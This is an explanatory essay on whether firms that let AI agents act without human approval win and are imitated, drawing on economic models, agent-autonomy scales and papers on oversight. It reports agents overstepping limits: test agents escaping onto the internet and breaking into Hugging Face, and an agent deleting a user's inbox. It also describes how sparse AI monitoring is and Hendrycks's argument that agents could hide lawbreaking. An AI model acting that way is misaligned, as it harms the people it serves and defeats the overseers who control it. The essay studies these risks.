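# Do Firms That Take Risks with AI Agents Win? The Winner-Take-Most Argument and Its Evidence

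## What a firm decides when it lets an AI agent act

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as email, files, code or payments. A chatbot can tell a customer how to request a refund, while an agent with access to the right accounts can find her order, check with the courier and send the money. Agents spread first among programmers and have begun to reach ordinary offices and shops. A firm that uses one has to decide how much the agent may do before a person checks its work.

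Competition may push firms to let AI agents act freely. One argument is that most firms that do so will fail, but a few will succeed so visibly that others copy them, and the practice will spread even though it is a bad bet on average. The opposing view is that reckless firms will suffer for it and other firms will learn from their mistakes. Both views use vague terms, especially "risk" and "winning", and treat letting an agent act as a single decision when it is several smaller ones.

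### Accounts, approvals and who is watching

Researchers disagree about what counts as an AI agent, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys the rival criteria. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling other software. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as software that can make plans to fit circumstances nobody specified in advance. For a firm, tools matter more than planning because they connect the agent to the bank account and customer records.

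A firm sets most of an agent's autonomy through routine administrative settings. It chooses which accounts the agent can log into, whether the agent can only read or also write, send and pay, and which actions need a person's approval. It can make an action easy to undo, for instance by holding each payment for a day, or let the action be final. It also chooses who monitors the agent and how closely, from a clerk who follows each case to a manager who skims a log once a week.

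A firm can restrict an agent much more reliably with a permission setting than with an instruction. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a Meta researcher's agent emptied her inbox after it lost her instruction to ask first. If the agent hadn't had permission to delete mail, it couldn't have done this even after losing the instruction.

An agent's capability does not determine any of these settings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice separate from capability. For example, a firm can let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run unsupervised all day, and require a far more capable agent to consult its user before every step. So a firm that drops human approval when it adopts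 a new model is making a choice, even if it says the model forced the change.

An AI agent has broad autonomy when it is allowed to take consequential or irreversible actions without a person approving each one. A bold adopter is a firm that grants this autonomy early, while a cautious adopter limits the agent's permissions and keeps human approval.

### A refund desk, from full approval to none

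A hypothetical online shop gets 1,000 refund requests a day. A clerk working alone needs four minutes per request to find the order, check the delivery, read the complaint and pay or refuse the refund. That comes to about 67 hours of work a day, or eight to nine clerks.

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user, and the refund desk can pass through all of them. As an *operator*, the clerk runs the case and has the agent fetch the order. As a *collaborator*, she shares the work with the agent and can take over at any point. As a *consultant*, she lets the agent lead and gives advice when it asks. As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or a refund needs her signature. As an *observer*, she can only read the log and hit an off-switch. Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026)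 traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation.

Suppose the shop starts cautiously. The agent prepares every case, and a clerk approves each refund before it is paid. If each approval takes a minute, the day's work falls from 67 hours to about 17, which two clerks can do. Next, the shop lets the agent pay refunds under $100 without approval. If that leaves 50 larger refunds a day, the clerks have less than an hour of work. Finally, the shop drops the approval step for all refunds, and customers get their money within seconds at any hour.

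On these numbers, the agent saves most of the labour even when people approve everything, and the last step saves less than an hour. But at a million requests a day, approving even one in twenty would take more than 800 hours. Oreskovic (2026), in *How to run a company when the AI agents vastly outnumber the humans*, quotes Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, on that sort of scale: "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops". MIT Sloan's *How to navigate the age of agentic AI*, which summarises a survey in which over a third of companies already deployed agents, says that too much supervision can cancel the benefit of autonomy and too little exposes the firm.

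Approval may also protect a firm less than it appears to. A clerk at the cautious desk presses the button nearly 500 times in a shift, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests, and announces that an automated check will replace manual approval as the default on several plans. Anthropic was promoting the replacement, and most of the requests were probably harmless. Still, if approvers aren't really reviewing requests, a firm that stops requiring approval gives up less protection than its written policy suggests.

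Without the button, the agent can repeat the same mistake with every customer, whereas clerks make different mistakes on different days. If someone loads a faulty price list on Friday evening, the agent can overpay every customer until Monday. A swindler who finds a complaint that always works can use it a thousand times or post it on a forum. He can also try prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent will read so that it follows them. And if the agent's account can open customer records as well as pay refunds, the shop could lose far more than refunds.

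Longer tasks make this worse. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing all 20 steps without an error is 0.95^20, or 36%. For a refund that takes five steps, the chance is 77%, which is still too low for handling payments. It also matters whether the answer can be checked. Diya Jolly of the accounting software firm Xero told Oreskovic that an agent can "probably" go pretty far where the outcome is deterministic, but that taking people out becomes hard where the decision involves judgement. An agent handling a refund can check whether the parcel arrived, but deciding whether the customer broke the item takes judgement.

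People still supervised most agents fairly closely in early 2026. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), Anthropic estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions. These figures come from one provider, whose own model classified the calls, and almost half the calls were for software engineering. New Claude Code users had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had changed how they supervised rather than simply stopped.

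### Averages, spreads and who pays

The dollar figures in this refund desk example are invented. Dropping approval saves about 17 hours of wages a day. With quicker service as well, the shop gains $200,000 a year over its cautious rival. In one year out of twenty, though, something goes badly wrong and costs the shop $5 million.

The *average result* is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Here that is 0.95 × $200,000 − 0.05 × $5,000,000, a loss of $60,000 a year compared with caution. *Variance* measures how widely the possible results spread around that average. It is the average of the squared distances from the average result, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about $1.1 million here. *Tail risk* is a small chance of a very large loss, in this case the one year in twenty that costs $5 million. A manager can easily miss this risk because most of the bold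 shops she sees in her trade are doing well. Nineteen in twenty finish any given year ahead, and about 60% get through ten years without the disaster.

An *external cost* is harm that falls on others and that the firm does not pay for. If half of the $5 million loss falls on customers whose card details leaked, and they never recover it, the shop's own expected gain becomes 0.95 × $200,000 − 0.05 × $2,500,000, or $65,000. The agent and the total harm are unchanged, but a careful owner would now switch off the approvals. Anyone who claims that broad autonomy is "a bad bet on average" therefore needs to specify whether they mean for the firm or for everyone affected.

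High variance can also have the opposite shape. Suppose nineteen of twenty bold firms lose $200,000 each and one gains $3 million. The average is again a loss, of $40,000, but most of the firms fail and one succeeds on a large scale. The copying story depends on this second shape, which the refund desk does not have because quick refunds will not earn a shop $3 million.

A prize that large usually requires a *winner-take-most market*, where the leading firm or few firms capture most of the profit, so rank matters more than absolute performance. Economists usually trace such markets to a few causes. Network effects make a product more useful to each customer as other customers join. Unit costs fall when a firm can spread a large fixed expense, such as writing software, over more buyers. A product may also improve with use, so the firm with the most customers learns fastest. These causes could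 all plausibly apply to a company that sells refund agents to thousands of shops, but they apply much less to the shops, which compete on products such as shoes or lamps and can all use the same agent. Arguments about AI and competition often move from firms that sell AI to firms that use it, but evidence about the sellers may not hold for the users.

### Selection, imitation and racing

Broad autonomy could spread through a trade in several ways. In *selection*, shops that let agents act without approval have lower costs, cut their prices and grow, while the cautious ones close. This can happen without anyone understanding why or changing their mind. In *imitation*, a cautious owner sees a rival thriving, credits the agent, rightly or wrongly, and copies the settings. In *deliberate racing*, an owner adopts the practice because she expects her rivals to adopt it and fears being last. She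 need not credit the agent with anyone's success, and may even think the practice dangerous.

People often confuse imitation, racing and selection because they look alike from outside: in each case, more firms stop requiring approval for their agents' actions every year. But they respond to different remedies. Good data on failures might persuade a firm that is imitating others to reconsider, but it would do little to change the behavior of a firm that is racing and already knows the odds. They also take different lengths of time, because selection happens only as firms grow or fail.

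### OpenClaw and the products that followed it

OpenClaw became an unusually visible case in early 2026. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it as free, open-source software in November 2025. Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, explains that it is a harness, not a model: the user picks an AI company's model, and OpenClaw adds a memory, connections to other software, and instructions for splitting a goal into subtasks. It runs on the user's own machine and can connect to email, calendars and messaging apps. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* says it set agents free "with minimal guardrails".

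OpenClaw caught on most strongly in China, where users called running an agent "raising a lobster", after its logo. On one Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it. A Shenzhen district offered up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) for "one-person companies". The security firm SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active instances in China in mid-March and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, which also mentions everyday uses such as answering takeaway customers. Steinberger said that employees might be fired for using OpenClaw at some American companies and for not using it at many Chinese ones.

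Enthusiasm is poor evidence of profit, and the count does not distinguish business use from personal use. According to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026), many non-technical users lost enthusiasm within a month because they found a local agent too difficult and expensive to set up. Gordon notes that engineers who charged 500 yuan to install the software would also charge to remove it. The authorities also warned government agencies and state-owned enterprises against putting it on work devices, Gordon adds.

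Larger companies still moved quickly. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese cloud providers offered OpenClaw or a spin-off within weeks, and OpenAI hired Steinberger. The chipmaker Nvidia launched a set of services for OpenClaw at a conference where its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "every single company" needed an OpenClaw strategy. By May, Google and Meta were testing their own personal agents, according to The Decoder's *Google and Meta race to build personal AI agents*, and Google had reportedly moved staff to this work from an earlier agent project. By early October, OpenAI had introduced Dots, agents that keep working after the user has left and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* lists them alongside Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark.

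Much of this copied the idea without the permissions. Nvidia advertised its version as more reliable and secure, Perplexity pitched itself as the safer alternative, and one entrepreneur called an Anthropic feature "OpenClaw for grown-ups", according to Axios. Meta lets users control which applications Muse can reach, and Muse can request their approval when a task needs it. A firm can be a *first mover*, the first to sell a new kind of product or adopt a new practice, without being reckless, and other firms can follow a reckless first mover without copying its recklessness.

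Selection is an unlikely explanation for so fast a rush, since hardly any firm can have failed by the end of March for lack of an agent product. Imitation and racing both fit, and we can't tell them apart from product launches alone. The launches also don't show whether, among firms that use agents, those that grant broad autonomy early come out ahead, or whether their success, real or apparent, leads cautious firms to follow them even where the bet is bad on average.

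## The case that risky adopters win and are copied

The argument that broad autonomy will spread even where it is a bad bet on average has five premises:

1. Supervising an agent costs a firm time and money.
2. Removing supervision widens the spread of possible results. Many firms that do it fail, and a few succeed on a very large scale.
3. The market rewards rank, so those few earn far more than a careful firm that performs nearly as well.
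4. Other firms see the successes and copy the practice.
5. Part of the harm falls on outsiders, so firms leave it out of their calculations.

If all five claims hold, risky practices spread even when they lower the average result. The claims about the cost of supervision and how much results vary are factual, and a firm could test them on its own agents. The claim about copying is also factual, but it is about how managers behave. The claims about rank and outsiders describe a firm's incentives, which depend on its market and the law.

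No one appears to have published the whole argument in this form. Several writers defend parts of it, though often with AI developers in mind rather than businesses that use agents, such as shops and insurers. They mostly leave out the many failures.

### A trade of forty shops

Copying can spread a risky practice even when selection alone would make it rarer. Suppose 20 bold and 20 cautious shops each start with $1 million of capital. A few years later, the cautious shops still have $1 million each, while 19 of the bold shops have lost half their capital and one has grown to $8 million. Despite that winner, the bold shops' share of total capital has fallen from 50% to 47%, or $17.5 million of $37.5 million. But if five cautious shops copy the winner and switch off their own approvals, the bold share rises to 60%.

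The Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads, separates the two effects:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is 1 for a bold shop and 0 for a cautious one, w is the factor by which the shop's capital grew, and a bar marks an average. The first term, selection, lowers the bold share by 3.3 percentage points. The second term, the effect of shops changing their settings, raises it by 13.3 points. If bold shops grow more slowly on average than cautious ones, boldness can spread only through the second term, whether shops switch to imitate a winner or because they are racing.

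The result changes in a market that rewards rank. Suppose the winner takes its extra $7 million from the cautious shops, $350,000 from each. They end with $650,000 each, while the bold shops average $875,000. The bold shops now hold 57% of the trade's capital without any copying. Boldness is the better bet for a single shop in this case, even though it shrinks the trade's total capital from $40 million to $30.5 million.

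The other premises can fail too. If supervision were free, firms would have no reason to drop it. If dropping it brought only a small, steady saving, the practice might still spread as ordinary cost-cutting, but there would be no standout winner to copy. If rank didn't matter, a cautious firm could stay profitable alongside a richer rival. And if no harm fell on outsiders, firms might still copy a bad practice by mistake, but they would bear all the losses themselves, and their owners and insurers would have good reason to stop it.

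### When checking costs more than doing

An agent might draft a contract for a dollar, while a lawyer still needs two hours to check it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this gap in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which stay scarce. More and more tasks therefore enter what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms can afford to automate the work but not to verify it.

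Catalini and colleagues call unverified deployment in this zone "privately rational". Suppose the lawyer's check costs $600 and prevents an expected loss of $1,000, half of which would fall on the client. By skipping the check, the firm saves $600 and takes on an expected loss of $500, so it gains $100 on average. The refund shop gained from dropping approvals in the same way once its customers bore half the damage. Supervision costs and harm to outsiders are enough to produce this result, even if no firm wins the market or copies a rival.

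Catalini and colleagues also give firms a reason to check AI output. They argue that when anyone can produce output cheaply, the ability to verify it may become a firm's most defensible advantage. They want liability rules to ensure that "safe scaling is not outcompeted by reckless deployment", which suggests they think reckless firms could win without such rules, but wouldn't necessarily. Their result is a theoretical prediction and doesn't measure how often firms skip checks.

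There is less doubt that supervising agents reduces their benefit. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that even effective oversight can undermine an agent's ability to operate autonomously, which is its "core value proposition". Vaidya (2026), in *I helped build Uber and Discord*, describes early adopters whose engineers now spend more time double-checking what agents have written and waiting for tests to run. His company sells infrastructure for agents, so he has an interest in the problem, but even he writes that "the rewards seem to outweigh the risks, but no one is entirely sure." A firm whose engineers spend too much time on checks can drop them, but it can also use fewer agents.

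### Natural selection among AI agents

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument from selection, though it applies the argument to AI systems rather than to firms. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents plausibly meet all three, because companies give them different goals and limits, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers leave some products for others.

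He then argues that agents with weaker constraints "will generally outperform" those with stronger ones because they have more options. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that an agent told never to break it can do, plus illegal things it can hide. Oversight also weakens over time. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, firms remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". Companies that resist this lose to competitors that don't, and companies with less capable designs copy the more capable ones.

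These claims come from a story that Hendrycks calls speculative and hypothetical, and two of its steps are weak. More options help an agent only if it uses them well. A constraint also protects the firm from the agent's misjudgements, and it may attract customers who wouldn't trust an agent without one. The long spell without corrections is also poor evidence of safety, though after a few years without a disaster, the owner of the refund desk might well conclude that the approvals were a waste of money.

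His historical evidence is about how AI systems are built. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning because it performed better, although its systems learn from data in ways that are much harder to inspect. This supports the claim that developers give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that firms with unsupervised agents beat firms with supervised ones.

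Hendrycks's argument also does not depend on many risky adopters failing. He argues that weakly constrained agents spread because they serve their owners better on average, just as the bold shops did better on average when their winner took its gains from cautious rivals. If he is right, giving agents broad autonomy is a good bet for the firm, and everyone else bears the damage. Learning more about rivals' failures would then give a firm little reason to change course.

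The investor David Sacks made a blunter version of the claim about AI developers on the *All-In* podcast in June 2024. He said that companies that care more about safety than others "are going to lose", and called this a "Darwinian effect". All-In Predictions (2025), a website that tracks forecasts from the podcast, rated this one inconclusive in November 2025, partly because there is no agreed ranking of which developers care most about safety. It also noted that some developers with a reputation for caution had raised large sums, which is at least weak evidence against Sacks's prediction.

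### Whether the boldest users set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the two had studied only the most cautious users, whereas the pace of adoption "will be determined by the most aggressive".

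Medicine is one of their main examples. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis holds long meetings, pays a vendor and trains its staff. Meanwhile, according to a study they cite, 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without going through their institutions. Another study they cite found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in one year. A cautious hospital or law firm may therefore have employees who take risks with AI without its knowledge.

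These figures measure how fast people started using AI, not how much they let it do alone. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for problems in her treatment plan still decides on the treatment. The essay also doesn't claim that aggressive adopters win their markets or that others copy them. It comes closest when it remarks that government archives may still resist computers, but the politician they ultimately report to won an election by being good at Twitter.

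Two smaller points in the essay are more directly about risky practice. In 2025 an untested update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on using it after it returned. The product seems to have lost few users despite this very public failure, though a single case can't show that reckless firms usually go unpunished. The AI Futures Project also mentions a study in which AI made programmers less productive, and argues that if the finding is true, people adopted AI quickly even while it made their results worse. That is close to the conclusion of the five premises, but the evidence is about programmers using AI tools and doesn't show whether there will be a few big winners.

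### What copying firms see

*AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* (Majors, 2026) describes a conference talk that is a composite of many. The speaker says AI finished a rewrite in a few weeks that would once have taken a year or more. Managers leave eager to show the recording to engineers who refuse to ship code they haven't read. But people who work with the speaker call the same projects a "horror show", and some teams are still cleaning up months later. Charity Majors, who wrote the piece, co-founded Honeycomb, a company that makes software for monitoring other software.

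In her account, the speaker may be telling an honest success story without ever having heard about the cleanup. Companies announce successes in blog posts and at all-hands meetings, while the problems come up during night shifts, in post-mortems and in private complaints. Such a story can therefore mislead the firms that copy it. Her imagined enthusiast argues for dropping code review because "Company X is doing it."

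Majors writes that teams that sit out while their competitors push ahead "could be out of business before the dust settles". She gives equal weight to the sceptics' fear that firms will end up with unreliable systems that nobody understands. She doesn't count the companies that have failed for either reason, and her post is best read as an experienced engineer's account of what people in her trade believe.

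Majors's example of a successful company, Fin (formerly Intercom), doesn't fit the picture of a reckless winner. The software company tripled its output in nine months, measured by merged code changes per person in research and development. Its backlog of product defects fell by more than half and its downtime by 35%, although code quality had declined for 18 months before it began to improve. Majors credits strong engineering discipline, fast feedback, a habit of measurement and more than a decade of in-house AI expertise. A rival that dropped code review to match Fin's speed would be copying the visible result without the discipline she credits for it, and would probably face the kind of cleanup described in the conference talk.

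Interest in a more guarded product can also lead people to try a riskier one. Axios reported that excitement over Anthropic's January 2026 release of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, drew more users to OpenClaw, which has minimal guardrails.

### The rival with no employees

Fear of a rival can push a firm to adopt AI agents before that rival exists. The consultancy BCG asks executives to imagine an insurer with no human staff that charges 50% lower premiums and settles claims in minutes. In this scenario, an established insurer's stock "tanks" within hours of the launch. BCG says that no true AI-only firm exists yet and that one could be five or 15 years away, but it sees "enormous competitive incentives" to create one and advises companies to start rebuilding their work around agents.

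The predicted advantages are mostly lower costs and greater speed. An AI-only firm would pay no wages, and BCG estimates that the price of using AI models falls about tenfold a year. Such a firm could also add agents when demand rose and remove them when it fell. But BCG expects customers to doubt whether a newly launched automated insurer would honour its policies, and suggests that older firms could act as its guarantors. BCG sells companies advice on this kind of change, so it benefits if executives find the scenario frightening.

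BCG also expects service quality to vary less at AI-only firms. This is compatible with the premise that removing supervision widens the spread of results, because quality can vary less from one customer to the next while profits vary more from one firm or year to another. An insurer's agent that handles every claim in the same way gives customers very consistent service, but it also repeats any mistake with all of them, so one error can give the insurer a terrible year.

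An insurer that acts on this scenario would be racing. It has no winner to imitate, only a forecast that one will appear.

### Adopting too fast or losing oversight altogether

Some writers conclude only that competition makes firms give AI agents broad autonomy somewhat faster than they should, while others conclude that it eventually removes human oversight altogether.

Fear of falling behind is enough for the modest conclusion. In *Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of reliance on AI, each participant's payoff is

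u = y − χ · max(0, ȳ − y)

where y is the participant's output, ȳ is the average output, and χ (chi) sets the penalty for falling below that average. Suppose heavy use of AI yields an output of 100 but costs a firm 12 in lost skills, while moderate use yields 90 with no such cost. Set χ at 0.5. If the other firms use AI moderately, a moderate firm gets 90 and a heavy user 88, so moderation pays. If the others use it heavily, the moderate firm falls 10 below the average and gets 85, so it does better to switch and take 88. Every firm can end up at 88 when all of them could have had 90.

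In that equilibrium no firm falls below the average, so none incurs the penalty, but the threat of it is enough to keep firms there. The result doesn't require a spectacular winner or a mistaken belief about one, and the loss can be small. Models of races between AI developers can give a worse result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms above a critical market size race even though success has negative expected value.

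The fullest recent statement of the strong conclusion is *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which covers only the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The paper, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that these companies are delegating their own research to AI agents and that competition will drive them on "until no human remains in the loop". It uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days of human work, and agents do their share almost instantly. Handing over the first five days of work makes the project about 5% faster. Once only ten days of human work remain, handing over another five doubles its speed, so companies have the strongest incentive to remove the last human steps.

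Companies have already handed much of the checking of AI agents to automated monitors. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review about 0.0001% of the activity or less. Nobody could read everything, and a small sample can be enough if the monitors choose it well. But the monitors are also AI systems, so a blind spot they share with the agents could go unnoticed.

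People still set the main research directions at these companies and make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, so the complete removal of human oversight is still a forecast. Pistillo and colleagues report, however, that the companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028. The forecast is more plausible for AI developers than for most firms that use agents. A developer whose models help build the next ones may turn a small lead into a lasting one, so it has a strong reason to avoid delays. By contrast, dropping the last approvals at the refund desk saved less than an hour of work a day.

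People could also lose control without pressure from rivals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that reliable oversight requires. Catalini and colleagues add that when firms automate entry-level work, fewer people gain the experience to become expert checkers later. This problem would remain even if every competitor agreed to keep human approval, because the approvers would gradually get worse at their jobs.

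## The case that reckless adopters are punished and others learn

A firm that stops supervising its AI agents and has an accident can lose customers, a lawsuit or its licence. People who doubt that risky adopters will win make two arguments from this. The first is that such losses push firms back towards caution before the practice spreads far. The second is that bold firms choose to bear the risks of experimenting, and other firms use the lessons for free. The first argument makes recklessness less worrying, but the second may suggest that firms take too few risks.

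### Controlling an agent without approving every step

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) argues that reckless adopters are punished and others learn from their mistakes. But it concedes that if a person has to approve every action, the approver usually becomes a rubber stamp or the system "is outcompeted by a less safe solution". This is close to the opposing claim that supervision costs too much to survive competition.

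They deny that a firm must then give up control, because approving every action is only one, extreme kind of oversight. A firm can also restrict what the agent can access, make its actions reversible, audit a sample of them, and have the agent pass uncertain cases to a person. It can also install a circuit breaker, which stops the system automatically when some measure crosses a limit.

Suppose the refund desk normally pays out $40,000 a day. If a faulty price list doubles every refund on a Friday evening, a circuit breaker set at $60,000 a day will stop the agent by Saturday, before anyone comes in on Monday. An error that raised every refund by a tenth would stay under the limit. But the breaker costs almost nothing to run, so a shop that uses it can be nearly as fast and cheap as one with no controls. If most controls are like this, reckless firms have only a small cost advantage.

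Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces, supported by regulation, will do the most to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Tests of current agents partly support this prediction. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* draws on a study that Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote, covering 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs. The agents behaved inconsistently from one run to the next, broke when the input changed slightly, and could not predict when they were likely to fail. A firm that ran such agents without controls would soon notice the everyday errors, but it could easily miss a rare and expensive one, like the refund desk's one-in-twenty disaster.

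Kapoor and Narayanan have since become less sure that companies will take precautions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with known methods of control, and write that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". A leading company can therefore fail to use controls even when they are cheap.

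### When careless firms pay for accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor define an AI arms race as competition to deploy increasingly powerful AI without adequate oversight, in which riskier firms may drive out safer ones. They accept that such races happen, and call races to the bottom on safety "historically extremely common". Their American examples include fire safety in garment factories, food safety in meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation.

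In their account, these races happened because companies did not pay for the harm they caused. Customers could not easily judge the safety of a product, nor workers the safety of a workplace, so careless firms lost little business. The races stopped once regulation made companies bear the cost. Governments can do this with inspections, liability for damage, or labels that show buyers which products are safe.

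This history supports the view that societies can correct reckless industries, but it offers much less evidence that customers will do so on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that market forces will "in many cases" give firms enough reason to prevent accidents, but market forces failed to do that in most of the past races they list.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the result to differ by sector. They argue that the safer driverless-car companies have done better commercially, partly because they were safer. In social media, by contrast, TikTok's success put pressure on its competitors to fill their feeds with algorithmic recommendations, and the companies arguably paid too little attention to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons for the difference. After a crash, people can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas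 researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do. Societies have also had over a century to develop safety standards for transport.

A firm's use of agents can resemble either sector. If a shop's agent overpays refunds, the loss appears in the shop's accounts. If it wrongly refuses one valid claim in fifty, the customers lose the money, and most will never learn that others had the same problem. The shop would have a much stronger incentive to fix the overpayments than the refusals.

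The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is sharpest in medicine. In September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that figures like the project's 76% of doctors using ChatGPT are weak evidence of risk, because most tasks are mundane even in a dangerous profession. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but for purposes that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The studies measured different things, so the 12% figure doesn't refute the 76% figure. Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on the argument that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot.

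However, they write in the same piece that rivalry in legal services and scientific research is so strong that the time AI saves feeds an arms race and brings society little benefit. For instance, if both sides in a lawsuit produce twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the court has twice as much to read.

The Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* says that the leading AI companies are already holding back out of self-interest, because they won't ruin themselves by "releasing products that drown them in lawsuits". This is plausible for products, but the attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was testing, before any customer could have refused to buy them.

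### Lawyers who filed unchecked briefs

A 2024 paper by the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned that organisations might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to rivals that did. Timothy B. Lee calls this a failure of imagination in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI.

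Lee had this problem himself when he tried Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It kept asking him to approve commands he often didn't understand, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. But the agent could reach only the files in one folder. Other coding agents run on a separate virtual computer, so the user can let the agent finish without approving each step, then check the result and delete everything if it is bad.

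Many software companies can already do that check. They run automated tests, have an experienced programmer read each change, and may release it to 1% of users before the rest. They built these procedures to catch human mistakes. Lee expects agents to make the procedures easier to carry out, since agents can write tests and leave programmers more time for review.

Lee also argues that competition has never forced careful industries to drop their checks. Banks and hospitals could get much more done with fewer meetings and less paperwork. They keep both because a serious mistake can bring in the regulator and ruin their reputation, and because staff don't get fired for asking for too much documentation. Lee allows that agents may nudge some organisations towards more risk, but finds it implausible that competition will make them "abandon human review altogether". This leaves open the possibility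 that firms will hand over authority somewhat faster than they should.

How much time a firm saves by skipping human review depends on how long the decision takes to carry out. Suppose an agent designs a factory in five minutes, managers review the design for a month, and builders need 18 months. Skipping the review shortens the project by only about 5%, which doesn't justify the risk of building the wrong factory. But a refund takes seconds to pay, so waiting for a clerk's approval can account for nearly all of the customer's wait. Lee's argument is therefore strong for factories, drug trials and mergers, but weak for the many small digital actions that firms are most tempted to automate. One of his readers raised the extreme case of a bodyguard, who can't wait for his employer's approval before acting. Lee accepted that armies will give machines some authority in combat, but he expects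 people to keep the larger decisions.

Another reader objected that people defer to anything they regard as expert, and that lawyers, academics and journalists had already accepted false statements from AI. Lee's reply, in the comments on Understanding AI, is the clearest example of correction that either side offers. He says that some lawyers who filed briefs without checking what the AI had written "got in big trouble", and the profession learned that it had to check. He calls this trial and error, in which people hand over a decision, some of them trust the system too much, and their punishment stops the mistake from becoming normal practice.

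The reader replied that law and medicine are unusual because they have institutions that challenge mistakes, and this seems right. In court, the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to check a suspicious citation. A named person signs the brief, and a judge can punish that person within weeks. A shop's refund agent has no comparable opponent or judge. Lee also names no case and gives no figures, so his example shows how correction can work but not how quickly or completely it did.

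Still, the argument can be tested. If Lee is right, firms in closely watched fields will keep or restore human review after the first public failures, without many of them going bankrupt first. If risky adopters win, firms will continue to drop human review even after such failures, because those that kept it will be losing business.

### Experiments that other firms use free

Nobody can be certain that a refund agent works well without approvals until some shop tries it. That shop loses money if the trial fails, but every shop in the trade can benefit if it succeeds. Economists who study experimentation treat this as a free-rider problem.

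Let p be the probability that the practice works, G the gain to each shop that uses it, L the loss to a shop that tries it and finds that it doesn't work, and N the number of shops. If one shop goes first and the rest copy only a success, then:

Value to the shop that goes first = pG − (1 − p)L

Value to the whole trade = pNG − (1 − p)L

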